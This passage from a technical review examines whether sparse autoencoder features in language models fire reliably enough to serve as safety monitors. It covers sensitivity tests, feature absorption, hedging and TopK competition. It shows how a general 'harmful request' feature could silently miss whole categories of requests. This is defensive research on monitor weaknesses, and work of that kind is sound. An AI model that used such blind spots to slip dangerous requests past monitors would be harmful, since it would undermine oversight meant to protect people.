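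Parts of speech are also unusually easy to test, because every sentence supplies labelled examples. To test a deception feature this way, a developer would first need a large collection of text in which people had reliably marked the deception. The developer could also use the same text to train a linear probe. The test by Tian and colleagues needs only the feature's own firings, which is an advantage for dangers that nobody has labelled.

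### Whether interpretability scores can stand in for a sensitivity test

Many SAEs already come with interpretability scores, but these are a poor substitute for the work of testing whether each feature fires reliably. Tian and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.24 between interpretability and sensitivity. Sensitivity was even more weakly correlated with how often a feature fires (−0.06) and with how closely its direction resembles that of another feature (0.06).

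The figure of 0.24 may understate the relationship, because interpretability scores are noisy. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored the same features repeatedly, each time with a new random draw of example passages. One of their four kinds of score was detection, the type Tian and colleagues used, in which a language model reads a description of a feature and predicts which passages activate it. Stable differences between features accounted for only about 18% of the variation in detection scores for one model and 7% for another. The rest came from the random choice of passages. Averages across many features were much steadier, which can hide how unstable the individual scores are.

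This noise pulls a correlation towards zero, and the standard correction is to divide the correlation by the square root of the stable share. If the scores for Gemma were as noisy as those in the study by van der Ben and colleagues, the true correlation could be between about 0.57 and 0.90. A correction this large is too uncertain to rely on, so it is unclear how closely interpretability and sensitivity are related. But developers have to choose features by the existing scores, which are a poor guide to sensitivity. Tian and colleagues also noticed the noise when they read the examples for features with high sensitivity but low interpretability scores, because most of those features looked interpretable.

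Even a perfectly stable interpretability score could fail to show that a feature misses text it should fire on. A typical test includes random passages on which the feature does not fire, but weapons requests are so rare that these passages would probably include none. A feature meant to detect weapons requests could therefore miss half of them and still get a perfect score.

A method can also do well on some of these tests without using the description at all. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined stored results from Neuronpedia for a test called fuzzing, in which a language model sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit a feature's description. For 500 features of GPT-2, the wrong examples had 3.6 marks on average and the right ones had 1.9. A simple rule that counted the marks reached an accuracy of 0.969, compared with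 0.838 for the language models, although it needed the number of marks in the wrong examples as an input. A version without that input still reached 0.902 on a new set of features, where the language models reached 0.844.

This finding shows that a score of 0.84 on the stored tests is not in itself evidence that a description is good. Chen found no sign that the language models were counting marks, and does not claim that published rankings of features are wrong. The detection test in SAEBench shows passages without marks, so counting them is impossible there. Chen recommends publishing every score next to the best score that a rule can reach without reading the description.

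*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports on SAEs trained on language models with random weights. These models had learned nothing about language, yet in many settings their SAE features received interpretability scores similar to those of features from a trained model.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and made parts of the SAE random. In one version, they fixed every feature's direction at a random value and trained only the rest of the SAE. In another, each direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. In a third, they fixed the encoder at random values, so a random projection of the activation vector determined when each feature fired.

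For each SAE, a language model described 200 features and then predicted which of 100 passages activated each one. The best random baselines scored 0.87 on average, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. The baselines also came close on two other standard tests, scoring 0.69 against 0.72 when single features were used to recognise concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 when features were changed to edit what the model says about a fact. In a separate experiment on artificial data with known features, SAEs recovered only 9% of those features while explaining 71% of the variance.

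The baselines are less limited than the word "random" suggests. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of up to 0.6 to some other direction that training favours. The encoder, which determines when a feature fires, was also trained in the versions with random directions. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the encoder instead, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7 on a test where guessing gives 0.5. Fully trained SAEs also did better by a statistically significant margin in about two-thirds of the comparisons on recognising concepts and editing facts. In the November 2026 revision, the researchers describe their work as "a critique of current evaluation methodology" and say that it is not a verdict against SAEs.

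The result from Korznikov and colleagues gives developers another reason not to rely on a good interpretability score alone when choosing features to monitor, because a feature whose direction is mostly random can score nearly as well. None of their tests measures whether a feature fires on new text like its own examples, so a sensitivity test on their baselines would be informative. If features with random directions proved much less reliable than trained ones, sensitivity would be a better sign than interpretability that training had found something real. If they proved just as reliable, a high sensitivity score would not show that a feature matches a concept inside the model, although the feature might still be useful for monitoring.

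## Why general features stay silent on specific cases

Feature absorption may explain part of the drop in sensitivity in wider SAEs. In absorption, a general feature stays silent wherever a more specific feature fires. Chanin et al. (2024; NeurIPS 2025) showed that an SAE can lower its training loss this way. The general feature then misses the same words or topics every time.

### How a silent feature lowers the loss

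Chanin and colleagues use the example of a feature for words that start with S. The word "short" starts with S, so the general concept is present whenever the specific one is. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" and the word "short" by perpendicular unit vectors p and c. The activation vector is p + c on "short" and p on "snake", which has no direction of its own in this example.

A person would want one feature that points along p and another that points along c. Both would fire on "short", each with an activation of 1. But the SAE can reconstruct the same vectors with one active feature if two things change. The specific feature's decoder direction becomes p + c, so it supplies the S part as well. The general feature's encoder weights become p − c, so its score on "short" is

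(p − c) · (p + c) = 1 − 1 = 0

and it doesn't fire. Its score on "snake" is still 1.

| Version | "snake": general, specific | "short": general, specific | Total activation on "short" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate features | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 2 |
| Absorption | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |

Both versions reconstruct both vectors exactly, so only the sparsity penalty differs, and it is lower with absorption. Many SAEs fix every decoder direction at length one, so the specific feature has to fire at √2, or about 1.41, which is still less than the total of 2 without absorption.

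Training can also reach this solution gradually. Chanin and colleagues consider partial versions, in which the general feature's encoder weights are p − δc and the specific feature's decoder direction is c + δp, with δ between 0 and 1. Every version reconstructs the inputs perfectly. The expected sum of the two activations is

q(2 − δ) + r

where q is the probability that both concepts are present and r is the probability that only the general one is. This sum falls steadily as δ rises, so each step towards full absorption lowers the loss. The proof covers only weights of this form, and it doesn't show that training always ends there.

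How much the general feature's recall falls depends on how many specific cases have their own features. Suppose ten S-words are equally common and three of them have their own features. Without absorption, the general feature fires on all ten words and the specific features fire on three, for a total of 13 firings. With absorption, the general feature doesn't fire on those three words, so the total drops to 10 and the general feature's recall falls from 10 in 10 to 7 in 10. Its specificity is still perfect, and its strongest examples don't show that three words are missing.

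Chanin and colleagues produced this pattern in artificial data by training a small SAE on sums of four known directions. The SAE recovered all four when they appeared independently. But when one direction appeared only alongside a second, more general one, the feature for the general direction stopped firing on inputs that contained both. Absorption also occurred in a BatchTopK SAE, which has no sparsity penalty. In that SAE, absorption frees an active slot for reconstructing something else.

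Absorption can also be partial. When the strength of the general concept varied, its feature fired at about 0.22 instead of 1.00 on inputs where both concepts had a strength of 1. It did not fire at all when the general concept's strength fell to 0.75. An alarm that triggers only on strong firings would miss both kinds of input. A weaker form of absorption appeared even when the specific concept occurred with the general one only 95% of the time.

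### The first-letter experiments

To measure absorption in a language model, researchers need a concept whose presence they can check on every input, so Chanin and colleagues chose the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts with a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word, and recorded the model's activations on that word. They trained linear probes on 80% of the words to recognise each letter and tested the probes on the rest. They then searched each Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 or 65,000 features for the feature that best matched each probe.

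No SAE's features matched the probes' accuracy. In one SAE, the feature for words starting with S had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.81. It fired on most S-words but not on "short", where a feature for variants of "short" fired instead. The "short" feature's direction was about a fifth as similar to the S probe's as the general feature's was, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction.

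The model also used this contribution. When the researchers set the "short" feature to zero, the model's score for the letter S fell sharply compared with its scores for other letters. After they removed the S component from the feature's direction, setting the feature to zero had no significant effect. So the model still had the information that "short" starts with S, but the SAE had moved it to the "short" feature.

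To count such cases, the researchers first identified the main feature or features for each letter. They allowed for several because a concept can split harmlessly, for example into one feature for capital L and one for lowercase l. They then collected words that the probe classified correctly but on which all the main features were silent. A word counted as absorbed if setting one other feature to zero had a much larger effect than doing so for any other, and if that feature's direction partly matched the probe's. The absorption rate is

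absorbed words / words of that letter that the probe classifies correctly

The absorption rate was higher in wider SAEs and in those with a lower L0, and it varied widely between letters. Absorption appeared in every SAE tested, including those the researchers trained on small Qwen and Llama models. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) separately reports absorption on 35% of one letter's tokens.

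L0 also affects which errors a feature makes. The letter features tended to have high specificity and low recall at a low L0, and the reverse at a high L0. The best compromise differed between letters, so a developer can't choose one L0 that suits every concept.

The absorption rate is probably an underestimate, because it leaves out words on which the main feature fires weakly and words where several features share the general concept's direction. The test also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. By then the model has copied the first letter to the position where it will write its answer, so changing the activations on the original word has little effect, even if absorption still occurs there. SAEBench replaces this intervention with a comparison of directions, which also works in later layers but gives weaker evidence that the model uses the absorbed information.

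### How far the result extends beyond spelling

First letters may be an extreme case, because an SAE may have separate features for a great many common words, each of which could absorb its word's first letter. Most concepts have fewer specific cases. But the argument from the loss applies to any general concept that is present whenever a specific one is, as long as the SAE has enough features to represent both.

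*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima et al., 2025) gives an example from a small model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 features, one feature fired on female words, including "she", "girl" and the names Lily and Sue. In an SAE with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature no longer fired on "Lily", which now had its own feature.

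Systematic tests on meaning are less common. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the measurement to families of concepts in GPT-2, but other recent work, such as *Tree SAE* (2026), still relies on the first letters of words.

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, studied families of nouns such as fruit and its members, but they use "absorption" for something different. In their account, the general direction replaces the specific ones. Suppose k members of a family are present at once, each consisting of the shared direction plus a part of its own with length α. Representing every member separately costs λk in sparsity and leaves no error. Representing only the shared direction costs λ and leaves an error of α²k. The shared direction is therefore the cheaper choice when

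λ ≥ α²k / (k − 1)

In SAEs trained on the small model Pythia-160M, the directions of general and specific features followed the order that this formula predicts, including for noun families set aside for a final test. The researchers had planned to score individual cases, but changed the measure after finding that family size dominated those scores. This is evidence that hierarchies of meaning shape an SAE's dictionary, but it doesn't show how often a general feature fails to fire on a specific case, which a developer building an alarm needs to know.

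### Feature hedging in narrow SAEs

Absorption gets worse with width, so a developer might choose a narrower SAE, but this leads to a different fault. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that when an SAE has too few features for the concepts in its inputs, it mixes concepts that tend to appear together, or tend not to, into the same feature.

The cause is the reconstruction error. Suppose an SAE has a single feature, and 30% of inputs are p, 10% are p + c and the rest are zero. If the feature points exactly along p, it leaves out c on a tenth of the inputs, and the average squared error is 0.10. Tilting the feature about 17 degrees towards c reconstructs p slightly worse and p + c much better, and the average error falls to about 0.07. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't change the best direction in this example, because the feature fires on the same inputs either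 way.

Hedging can cause both false alarms and misses. A feature for p that has mixed in some of c may fire when c appears without p. If c usually appears without p, the best direction can contain a negative amount of c. The feature's score then drops when both are present, possibly below the level at which it fires. In the artificial experiments, both kinds of mixing disappeared when the SAE had one feature for each concept and the concepts were merely correlated. But if one concept appeared only with the other, a wide enough SAE would show absorption instead of hedging.

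Nobody knows the full list of concepts in a language model, so the researchers measured hedging indirectly. They added 64 features to a trained SAE and continued training it alongside a copy without the new features. If an old feature had mixed in a concept that a new feature now represented, the old feature's decoder direction should lose that component. Absorption changes the general feature's encoder but not its decoder direction, so it can't explain such a loss.

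Hedging was much worse in narrow SAEs, but it occurred at every width tested, from 128 to about 65,000 features. In one case, the researchers added a single feature, which came to represent links to style sheets in web pages. The old feature that changed most represented "rel", an HTML attribute that such links use. The experiments didn't include SAEs with a million features or models with more than about 2 billion parameters, so it is unclear how much hedging remains at larger scales.

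### What Matryoshka SAEs repair

A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, contains several dictionaries inside one another. The smallest might consist of the first 128 features, the next of the first 512, and so on. Bussmann and colleagues train each dictionary to reconstruct the activation vector without the features outside it:

L(x) = Σ_m ‖x − x̂_m‖²

Here x̂_m is the reconstruction from the first m features, and the sum is over the chosen dictionary sizes. Training usually adds another term to keep features from going dead.

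Suppose the smallest dictionary contains the "starts with S" feature but not the "short" feature. On "short", its squared error is 1 if the general feature fires, because only c is missing, and 2 if it doesn't. The nested loss therefore favors general features that keep firing. In an ordinary SAE, the general feature can fail to fire without adding error, because the "short" feature makes up for it.

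Bussmann and colleagues found that general features in a Matryoshka SAE stayed active on artificial data when specific ones fired. On Gemma-2-2B, the Matryoshka SAE had much less absorption than other SAEs but slightly worse reconstruction. They argue that absorption, which many had thought a fundamental fault, has a fairly simple remedy. The results give some support to trying to repair SAEs before giving up on them.

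However, Chanin and colleagues argue that Matryoshka SAEs trade absorption for hedging, because the inner dictionaries are themselves narrow SAEs and so are subject to hedging. Absorption subtracts some of the specific concept from the general feature's encoder, while hedging adds some. The researchers therefore gave the inner dictionaries less weight in the loss so that the two effects would cancel out.

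This produced a nearly perfect SAE on artificial data when the specific concepts were equally common, but no single weight worked for all of them when their frequencies differed. With the best compromise weight, the general feature still hedged on the most common specific concept and showed some absorption of the rarest one. This could be a problem for safety monitoring if the rarest requests are also the most dangerous.

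On Gemma-2-2B, moderately reducing the inner weights improved several benchmark scores over both ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs, and absorption stayed low. The researchers trained ten SAEs for each setting, so the gains are less likely to be due to chance. They don't expect the method to remove either fault completely. Tian and colleagues also found that sensitivity fell as Matryoshka SAEs got wider, so reducing absorption has not been enough to make features equally reliable at every width.

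### Testing SAEs where the true features are known

When a feature doesn't fire on a concept in a language model, it is hard to tell whether the feature missed the concept or the model never represented it as one direction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, avoid this problem by generating artificial activations from 16,384 known directions. About two-thirds of these belong to hierarchies, in which a specific concept appears only when the more general concept does. The directions overlap slightly, as researchers believe they do in language models, and some concepts are correlated. Each input contains 34 concepts on average.

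The researchers trained SAEs with 4,096 features, deliberately fewer than the number of true concepts, and matched each feature to the true direction it most resembled. They then checked whether each feature fired when its concept was present. As L0 increased, recall rose and specificity fell, the same trade-off as with first letters. Matryoshka SAEs did best, with an average F1 of about 0.88, even though their reconstructions were relatively poor. Linear probes trained on labelled examples of the 4,096 most common concepts had an average F1 of 0.974, with a specificity of 0.980 and a recall of 0.968.

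An F1 score doesn't determine the miss rate. A feature with an F1 of 0.88 misses 12% of cases if its specificity and recall are equal, but about 21% if its specificity is perfect. The probes missed about 3%, despite an average AUROC of 0.9999.

The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because they used labels and the researchers chose each probe's threshold to maximise its F1, while an SAE feature counted as firing whenever its activation was above zero. A developer with labelled examples could tune a feature's threshold too, which might close some of the gap. But raising the threshold can only remove false alarms, not recover cases where the feature has zero activation.

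Every concept in the artificial data is a single direction by design, so these results can't be explained by the common defence that language models may not represent every concept that way. SAEs therefore have faults of their own, at least when they have fewer features than there are concepts. The size of those faults in a language model is less certain, because nobody knows how many concepts the model contains or how strongly they are related. For this reason, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend using their benchmark alongside tests on real models.

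### How noisy the absorption score is

Much of the case for new kinds of SAE rests on benchmark scores. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, May 2026) examined six of the evaluations in SAEBench. The audit leaves out the absorption score because that score diagnoses a specific fault and doesn't measure overall quality, so it gives no figure for how much the absorption score would change on a rerun.

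Other scores call for caution because they vary between runs. Chanin ran each evaluation five times on the same SAE, changing only the test's random choices. When a classifier could use just one feature, its accuracy averaged 0.722 with a standard deviation of 0.009. Two SAEs tested once each would have to differ by about 0.035 for the gap to be reliable. Training adds more variation. In a comparison of four similar Matryoshka designs, each trained three times, the best design on several scores was different in every round.

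Two evaluations that remove features and measure the effect on a classifier had worse problems. At some settings, their scores fell as an SAE received more training. Chanin advises against using either. The rebalanced Matryoshka SAEs had improved on one of the two, so that improvement is weaker evidence in their favor.

The absorption score probably has some of the same noise. A small classifier first chooses the main features for each letter, and a different choice would change which words count as misses. In the original version, the researchers examined at most 200 missed words per letter, so sampling alone gives the share of misses counted as absorbed a standard error of up to about 3.5 percentage points. Averaging over letters reduces this error, but the letters differ widely. The finding that absorption rises with width and sparsity is much more secure than a small difference between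 two SAEs, because it comes from a large collection of them.

### Which harmful requests a general feature would miss

Suppose an SAE has a general "harmful request" feature along with narrower features for nerve agents, card fraud and stalking. If the model represents harmfulness as a direction present in all these requests, absorption would tend to stop the general feature from firing on the kinds that have their own features. With ten equally common categories of harmful request, it might fire on every request in seven and on none in the three that have narrower features. A monitor using only the general feature would then have 70% recall, the same as if it missed three in ten requests at random, but a person asking for something in a missed category could get past it every time.

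The studies of absorption have not tested harmful requests, and the model may not have a general direction for harmfulness. Smith and colleagues suspect that harmful intent may not be a simple function of a few concepts. If there is no general direction, the feature may miss whole categories of requests because its label is too broad. Absorption and an overly broad label call for different remedies, and a developer can tell them apart by looking at which features fire on the missed requests. If absorption is the cause, a narrower feature should fire, and its direction should contain part of the general feature's direction. Removing that part should weaken the model's tendency to treat the request as harmful, just as removing the S component from the "short" feature removed its effect on spelling.

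Hedging would leave a different pattern. A general feature that had mixed in a topic common in harmful requests, such as chemistry, might fire on harmless chemistry questions. If the feature contained a negative amount of a topic that rarely accompanies harm, such as cooking, it might miss a request for a poison written as a recipe. A developer would need to measure recall and false alarms separately for each kind of request to find either pattern, with enough examples of the rare kinds to notice if the feature never fires on them.

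## How competition for active slots makes features drop out

Absorption makes a general feature miss the same specific cases every time. A feature in a TopK SAE can also fire on one wording of a sentence but not on another with the same meaning. In September 2026, Huang and colleagues traced many of these misses to the rule that only the k highest-scoring features can be active at once. A feature may keep a good score when the sentence is reworded and still drop out because other features score higher.

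They also found that raising k made features less reliable, whereas Tian and colleagues had found that features were more sensitive in SAEs with a higher L0. A developer choosing an SAE for monitoring needs to know which result applies.

### How a feature loses its place

Huang and colleagues measure sensitivity by rewording texts on which a feature fires and checking whether the feature still fires. Their SAEs keep the k highest scores and then apply a ReLU, so a feature can drop out either because other features push it out of the top k or because its own score falls to zero or below while it is still in the top k.

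These two failures need different remedies because competition causes only one of them, being pushed out. If the kth highest score on a text is negative, every feature with a positive score is in the top k, so no competitor can push it out. Such texts become more common as k grows. On these texts, a feature stops firing only because its own score has fallen, and a rule that ignored rank would miss it too.

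To measure how close a feature is to being pushed out, the researchers define its active margin:

m_i(z) = a_i(z) − c_i(z)

Here a_i(z) is the feature's score on the activation vector z, and c_i(z) is the kth highest score among all the other features. The feature is in the top k when the margin m_i(z) is positive. If rewording the text changes the margin by η, the feature leaves the top k when η is below −m_i(z). This happens with probability F(−m_i(z)), where F is the cumulative distribution of η. If rewording affects most features about equally, those with small margins should drop out most often. A feature can drop out even if its own score doesn't fall, because the margin also shrinks when competitors' scores rise.

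In an SAE with k = 128, one feature ranked 128th, the last place in the top k, on the sentence "BIGBANG is one of those musical entities that transcends language". Its score was only 0.022 higher than that of the feature in 129th place. When GPT-4o reworded the sentence as "BIGBANG is a musical group that surpasses language barriers", the feature fell to 155th. In another example, a feature fell from 128th to 205th when "favorite color" became "most cherished color".

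These examples show features leaving the top 128, but those features did not necessarily stop firing. Huang and colleagues warn that the original score in such cases is often zero or negative. If the BIGBANG feature's original score was zero or negative, the ReLU set it to zero, so the feature was not active on the original sentence either.

### What happens as k grows

For their main experiment, Huang and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. They trained three SAEs for each combination of three widths (3,072, 6,144 and 12,288 features) and three values of k. They checked by hand that GPT-4o's paraphrases kept the meaning of the originals. They classed features as "rare" if they fire on 0.5–5% of activation vectors, "medium" if they fire on 5–50% and "common" if they fire on at least half.

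| k | Sensitivity of rare features | Texts with a crowded cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.645 | 10% |
| 64 | 0.591 | 27% |
| 128 | 0.497 | 54% |

A cutoff counts as crowded when the kth score is less than 0.01 above the next one. Few features score very high on a text and many score near the middle, so neighbouring scores get closer together further down the ranking, and crowding is likely at large k.

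Width had little effect on the sensitivity of rare features, which was 0.575 in the narrowest SAEs, 0.589 in the middle ones and 0.570 in the widest, averaged over the three values of k. Reconstruction improved as k rose, and the error in the widest SAEs fell from 1.35 to 0.89. A developer who chose k by reconstruction error alone would therefore pick the SAEs whose rare features were least reliable on this test.

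The margin predicted which features would drop out. In an SAE with 12,288 features and k = 128, the researchers sorted 37,756 cases into eight equal groups by margin. After rewording, 94.1% of the group nearest the cutoff left the top 128, compared with 44.7% of the fifth group and 0.6% of the group farthest away. The margin predicted dropout with an AUROC of 0.73 at layer 8 and between 0.75 and 0.85 at six other layers. The 94.1% needs care because, with almost exactly 128 cases for each of the 295 text pairs, the groups appear to include every feature in the top 128, even those that the ReLU had set to zero.

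The evidence that the decline is specific to rare features is weaker. When width and k rose together, from 3,072 features with k = 32 to 12,288 with k = 128, the sensitivity of rare features fell from 0.650 to 0.585. The sensitivity of medium features fell by about as much, from 0.683 to 0.617. Only common features stayed close to perfect, falling from 0.998 to 0.956, but the wider SAE had just 24 of them.

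The exact scores are also uncertain, because two of the published tables give different values, 0.585 and 0.454, for rare features in the same kind of SAE, apparently on the same test. The value of 0.454 fits the main experiment's averages better. If 0.585 were right, the SAEs with 12,288 features would have averaged about 0.56 at the two smaller values of k, and raising k to 128 would not have made features less reliable at that width.

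The share of texts with a crowded cutoff is a poor guide to how reliable one SAE is compared with another, although a feature's own margin does help predict whether that feature will drop out. With 200,000 training tokens, 66.5% of texts had a crowded cutoff and rare features had a sensitivity of 0.793. With ten million tokens, crowding fell to 54.0%, but sensitivity also fell, to 0.585. In an SAE for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, 74.4% of texts had a crowded cutoff, yet rare features still fired on 93% of paraphrases.

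### Training features to keep their rank

Huang and colleagues tried to prevent dropouts by adding a penalty to the usual reconstruction loss. At each training step, they take a text x and its paraphrase x′ and compute

L_rank = λ · mean over i in S(x) of max(0, γ − (a_i(x′) − B(x′)))

S(x) is the set of features that fire on the original text, and a_i(x′) is the score of one of them on the paraphrase. B(x′) summarises the scores of the features just below the cutoff, which are the ones most likely to take its place:

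B(x′) = τ · (log Σ_j exp(a_j(x′)/τ) − log R)

The sum covers the R features ranked k + 1 to k + R on the paraphrase, which are the 129th to 136th with the chosen values of k = 128 and R = 8. B(x′) is a kind of average that gives more weight to higher scores, and τ, set to 1, controls how much more. No penalty applies if the feature's score exceeds B(x′) by at least γ, set to 0.01. The coefficient λ, set to 0.004, determines the penalty's weight relative to reconstruction.

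Suppose R is 2 and the two competitors score 0.30 and 0.10, so B(x′) is about 0.205. A feature that fired on the original and scores 0.15 on the paraphrase is 0.055 below B(x′), and its penalty is 0.065 before multiplying by λ. If it scored 0.25, its penalty would be zero. Training can reduce the penalty by raising the feature's score on the paraphrase or by lowering its competitors' scores.

The researchers compared this penalty with several alternatives in SAEs with 12,288 features and k = 128, training five SAEs for each.

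| Change to training | Sensitivity of rare features | Crowded cutoffs | Reconstruction error | Features that ever fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.585 | 54.0% | 0.880 | 96.7% |
| Rank penalty | 0.707 | 54.4% | 0.888 | 96.7% |
| Make the sets of active features agree | 0.655 | 53.7% | 0.886 | 96.6% |
| Pull the paired activations together | 0.505 | 54.0% | 0.881 | 96.8% |
| Widen the gap at every cutoff | 0.428 | 26.8% | 3.584 | 73.2% |
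| Widen the gap for rare features only | 0.562 | 52.2% | 0.819 | 97.3% |

Widening the gap at every cutoff halved the crowding, but it also made rare features less reliable, quadrupled the reconstruction error and left many features that never fired. The rank penalty worked better, even though it didn't reduce the crowding. Keeping the right features above the cutoff seems to help, whether or not others are just below it.

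These scores may be too favourable because they come from the same 148 text pairs that the researchers used to choose the penalty and its settings. On 1,712 new pairs, the rank penalty raised the sensitivity of rare features from 0.467 to 0.555, but these features still failed to fire on about 45% of the paraphrases. Other models had less room to improve. Sensitivity rose from 0.929 to 0.946 in Qwen and fell from 0.647 to 0.639 in Gemma-2-9B, a change small enough to be noise.

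The rank penalty also made rare features fire more often on unrelated text, which could cause false alarms in a monitor. Huang and colleagues measured how often rare features that fire on one text also fire on a paraphrase of a different text. The penalty raised this rate from 45.2% to 50.7%, while the rate on the correct paraphrase rose from 69.0% to 75.5%. The gap between the two grew by only one percentage point, so most of the improvement came from features firing more readily in general. The researchers report elsewhere that false positives on unrelated text stay low, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. Lowering an alarm's threshold would also catch more requests and cause more false alarms, without new training.

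### Why another study found that more active features help

The results of the two studies differ for width as well as L0. Tian and colleagues found that features were less sensitive in wider SAEs, whereas in the GPT-2 experiment sensitivity barely changed with width. The activation rule probably doesn't fully explain these differences. Tian and colleagues' clearest evidence comes from 29 JumpReLU SAEs, but they saw the same general trend with L0, with more noise, in a larger collection of generally smaller SAEs that included TopK ones.

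A more likely reason is that the tests start from different firings. Tian and colleagues mostly use a feature's strongest examples, while the paraphrase test also counts weak firings. Raising k from 32 to 128 adds the features ranked 33rd to 128th, which are the weakest active features on each text and the most easily displaced. They lower the average reliability even if the strong firings become more reliable.

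The margins reported by Huang and colleagues fit this explanation. The two groups farthest from the cutoff had average ranks of about 10 and 26, and only about 4% of their members left the top 128 after rewording. The second group's average rank fell to about 38 on the paraphrases, so many of its features would have dropped out if the cutoff had been 32. With the same scores, a larger k could therefore look better for strong firings but worse for all firings together. This comparison is only suggestive, because an SAE trained with k = 32 would learn different features.

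Another difference is that Huang and colleagues' paraphrase test averages the vectors of up to 64 tokens into one, even though they trained their SAEs on single-token vectors. Before the activation rule, a feature's score on the average vector is the average of its scores on the tokens. A feature that scores 30 on one token and −1 on 59 others would average about −0.5. It would not fire in this test, although a monitor reading every token could detect it firing strongly.

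The averaged vectors seem to behave very differently from single tokens. Features count as rare if they fire on at most 5% of ordinary vectors, but the rare features in the test fired on 45% of paraphrases of unrelated texts. The validation score also covers 918 firings that seem to come from only about 131 of the 2,599 rare features. (The paper describes 131 as the number active on each text, but a vector can have at most 128 active features.) The test may therefore mostly measure a small group of features that respond to averaged text. Training with the rank penalty also used averaged vectors, so the penalty's benefit for a monitor that reads single tokens is unknown.

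"Rare" also refers to very different firing rates across the studies. A feature that fires on 0.5–5% of tokens would fire 10,000 to 100,000 times in two million tokens, whereas Tian and colleagues included features with as few as 15 activating passages in a sample of that size. With k = 128 and 12,288 features, the average feature can fire on about 1% of tokens, so the "rare" group includes fairly typical features. About 8,760 of the 11,892 features that ever fired did so less often than this group, and the researchers left them out of the averages. In the million-feature Gemma Scope SAE, by comparison, the average feature fires on about 0.01% of tokens.

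Changing only k or only width also moves features between the frequency groups. At a width of 12,288, the average feature can fire on about 0.26% of tokens when k is 32, which is below the "rare" range, but on about 1% when k is 128. The experiment may therefore compare different kinds of features at different values of k. Tian and colleagues reweighted their features to correct for frequency and still found both of their trends. Averaging over all frequencies probably wouldn't reverse the GPT-2 result, because medium and common features also became less reliable when width and k rose together.

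Raising L0 may help only up to a point and then do harm. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained SAEs on artificial data with 50 concepts, of which 11 were present on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered the concepts exactly. With an L0 of 5, every feature mixed several concepts, and with an L0 of 18, some did. Reconstruction error was a poor guide to whether the features were correct. At an L0 of 5, the SAE with mixed features had a lower error (2.73) than one built from the true concepts (4.88).

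Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that classifiers using a few SAE features worked best at an L0 of around 200 in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. The Gemma Scope SAEs that Tian and colleagues tested had L0 values from 20 to 200, so raising L0 would have brought them closer to that value. If the best L0 for GPT-2 is well below 128, the SAEs in the paraphrase experiment moved away from it as L0 rose, but this is a guess without a similar measurement for GPT-2.

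The GPT-2 SAEs were also small and were trained on at most ten million tokens, whereas Bussmann and colleagues used a billion to train BatchTopK SAEs of the same widths on the same GPT-2 layer. The sensitivity of rare features was still falling as training went on, so it is unclear what a fully trained SAE would show.

The disagreement about width may be largely due to the different sizes of the SAEs tested. The widest GPT-2 SAE had 12,288 features, while the narrowest Gemma Scope SAE that Tian and colleagues tested had about 65,000. When Huang and colleagues widened an SAE for Gemma-2-9B from 16,384 to 65,536 features and kept k at 64, the sensitivity of rare features fell from 0.672 to 0.647. This small drop matches the trend in the larger SAEs. Crowding stayed at about 18.5%, so something other than a crowded cutoff, such as absorption, probably caused the drop.

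To settle the question about L0, researchers would need to train SAEs on one model and vary width and L0 separately, over ranges that cover both studies. They could then run the same paraphrases through every SAE, score each token instead of an average, and compare features that fire equally often, with separate results for strong and weak firings. If strong firings became less reliable as k grew, a developer should prefer a small k. If only weak firings did, a larger k would do little harm to an alarm that ignores them. Rescoring the existing GPT-2 SAEs token by token would be an easy first step.

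Artificial data could show how many misses come from competition. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found in SynthSAEBench that a higher L0 raised recall but lowered precision (the share of firings that are correct). Researchers could use the same benchmark to generate pairs of vectors that share one concept but differ in the others, much as two wordings of a request might. They could then count how often a TopK feature misses the shared concept because other features outrank it and how often because its own score is too low.

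### Whether a fixed threshold avoids the problem

In a JumpReLU SAE, a feature fires whenever its score exceeds its own threshold, so higher-scoring features cannot push it out. BatchTopK SAEs also avoid competition after training, when they apply one threshold to every feature. With a TopK SAE, a developer could ignore the ranking and compare a feature's raw score with a threshold. Monitoring doesn't require reconstructing the activation vector, so the developer doesn't need to limit the number of active features.

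That threshold is hard to choose. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) used an angular tolerance of 0.1 as a pragmatic cutoff between truly inactive features and weakly aligned ones in SAEs without learned thresholds. Labelled examples would give a developer a better basis for the choice.

Features can still drop out near their thresholds when those thresholds are fixed. Huang and colleagues repeated their test on a Gemma Scope JumpReLU SAE for Gemma-2-9B, with about 16,000 features and an L0 of 67. After rewording, 61.8% of the tenth of firings nearest the threshold disappeared, compared with 1.5% of the tenth farthest away. About 24% of all 9,174 firings disappeared. This test probably used averaged vectors too, because there were about 62 firings for each pair of texts, close to the SAE's L0 for a single vector.

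The average distance above the threshold also shrank in every group. In one middle group, it fell from 0.94 to 0.54. Some of this shrinkage would happen even if rewording raised scores as often as it lowered them, because the test starts only from texts on which a feature fired, which favours texts where its score happened to be high.

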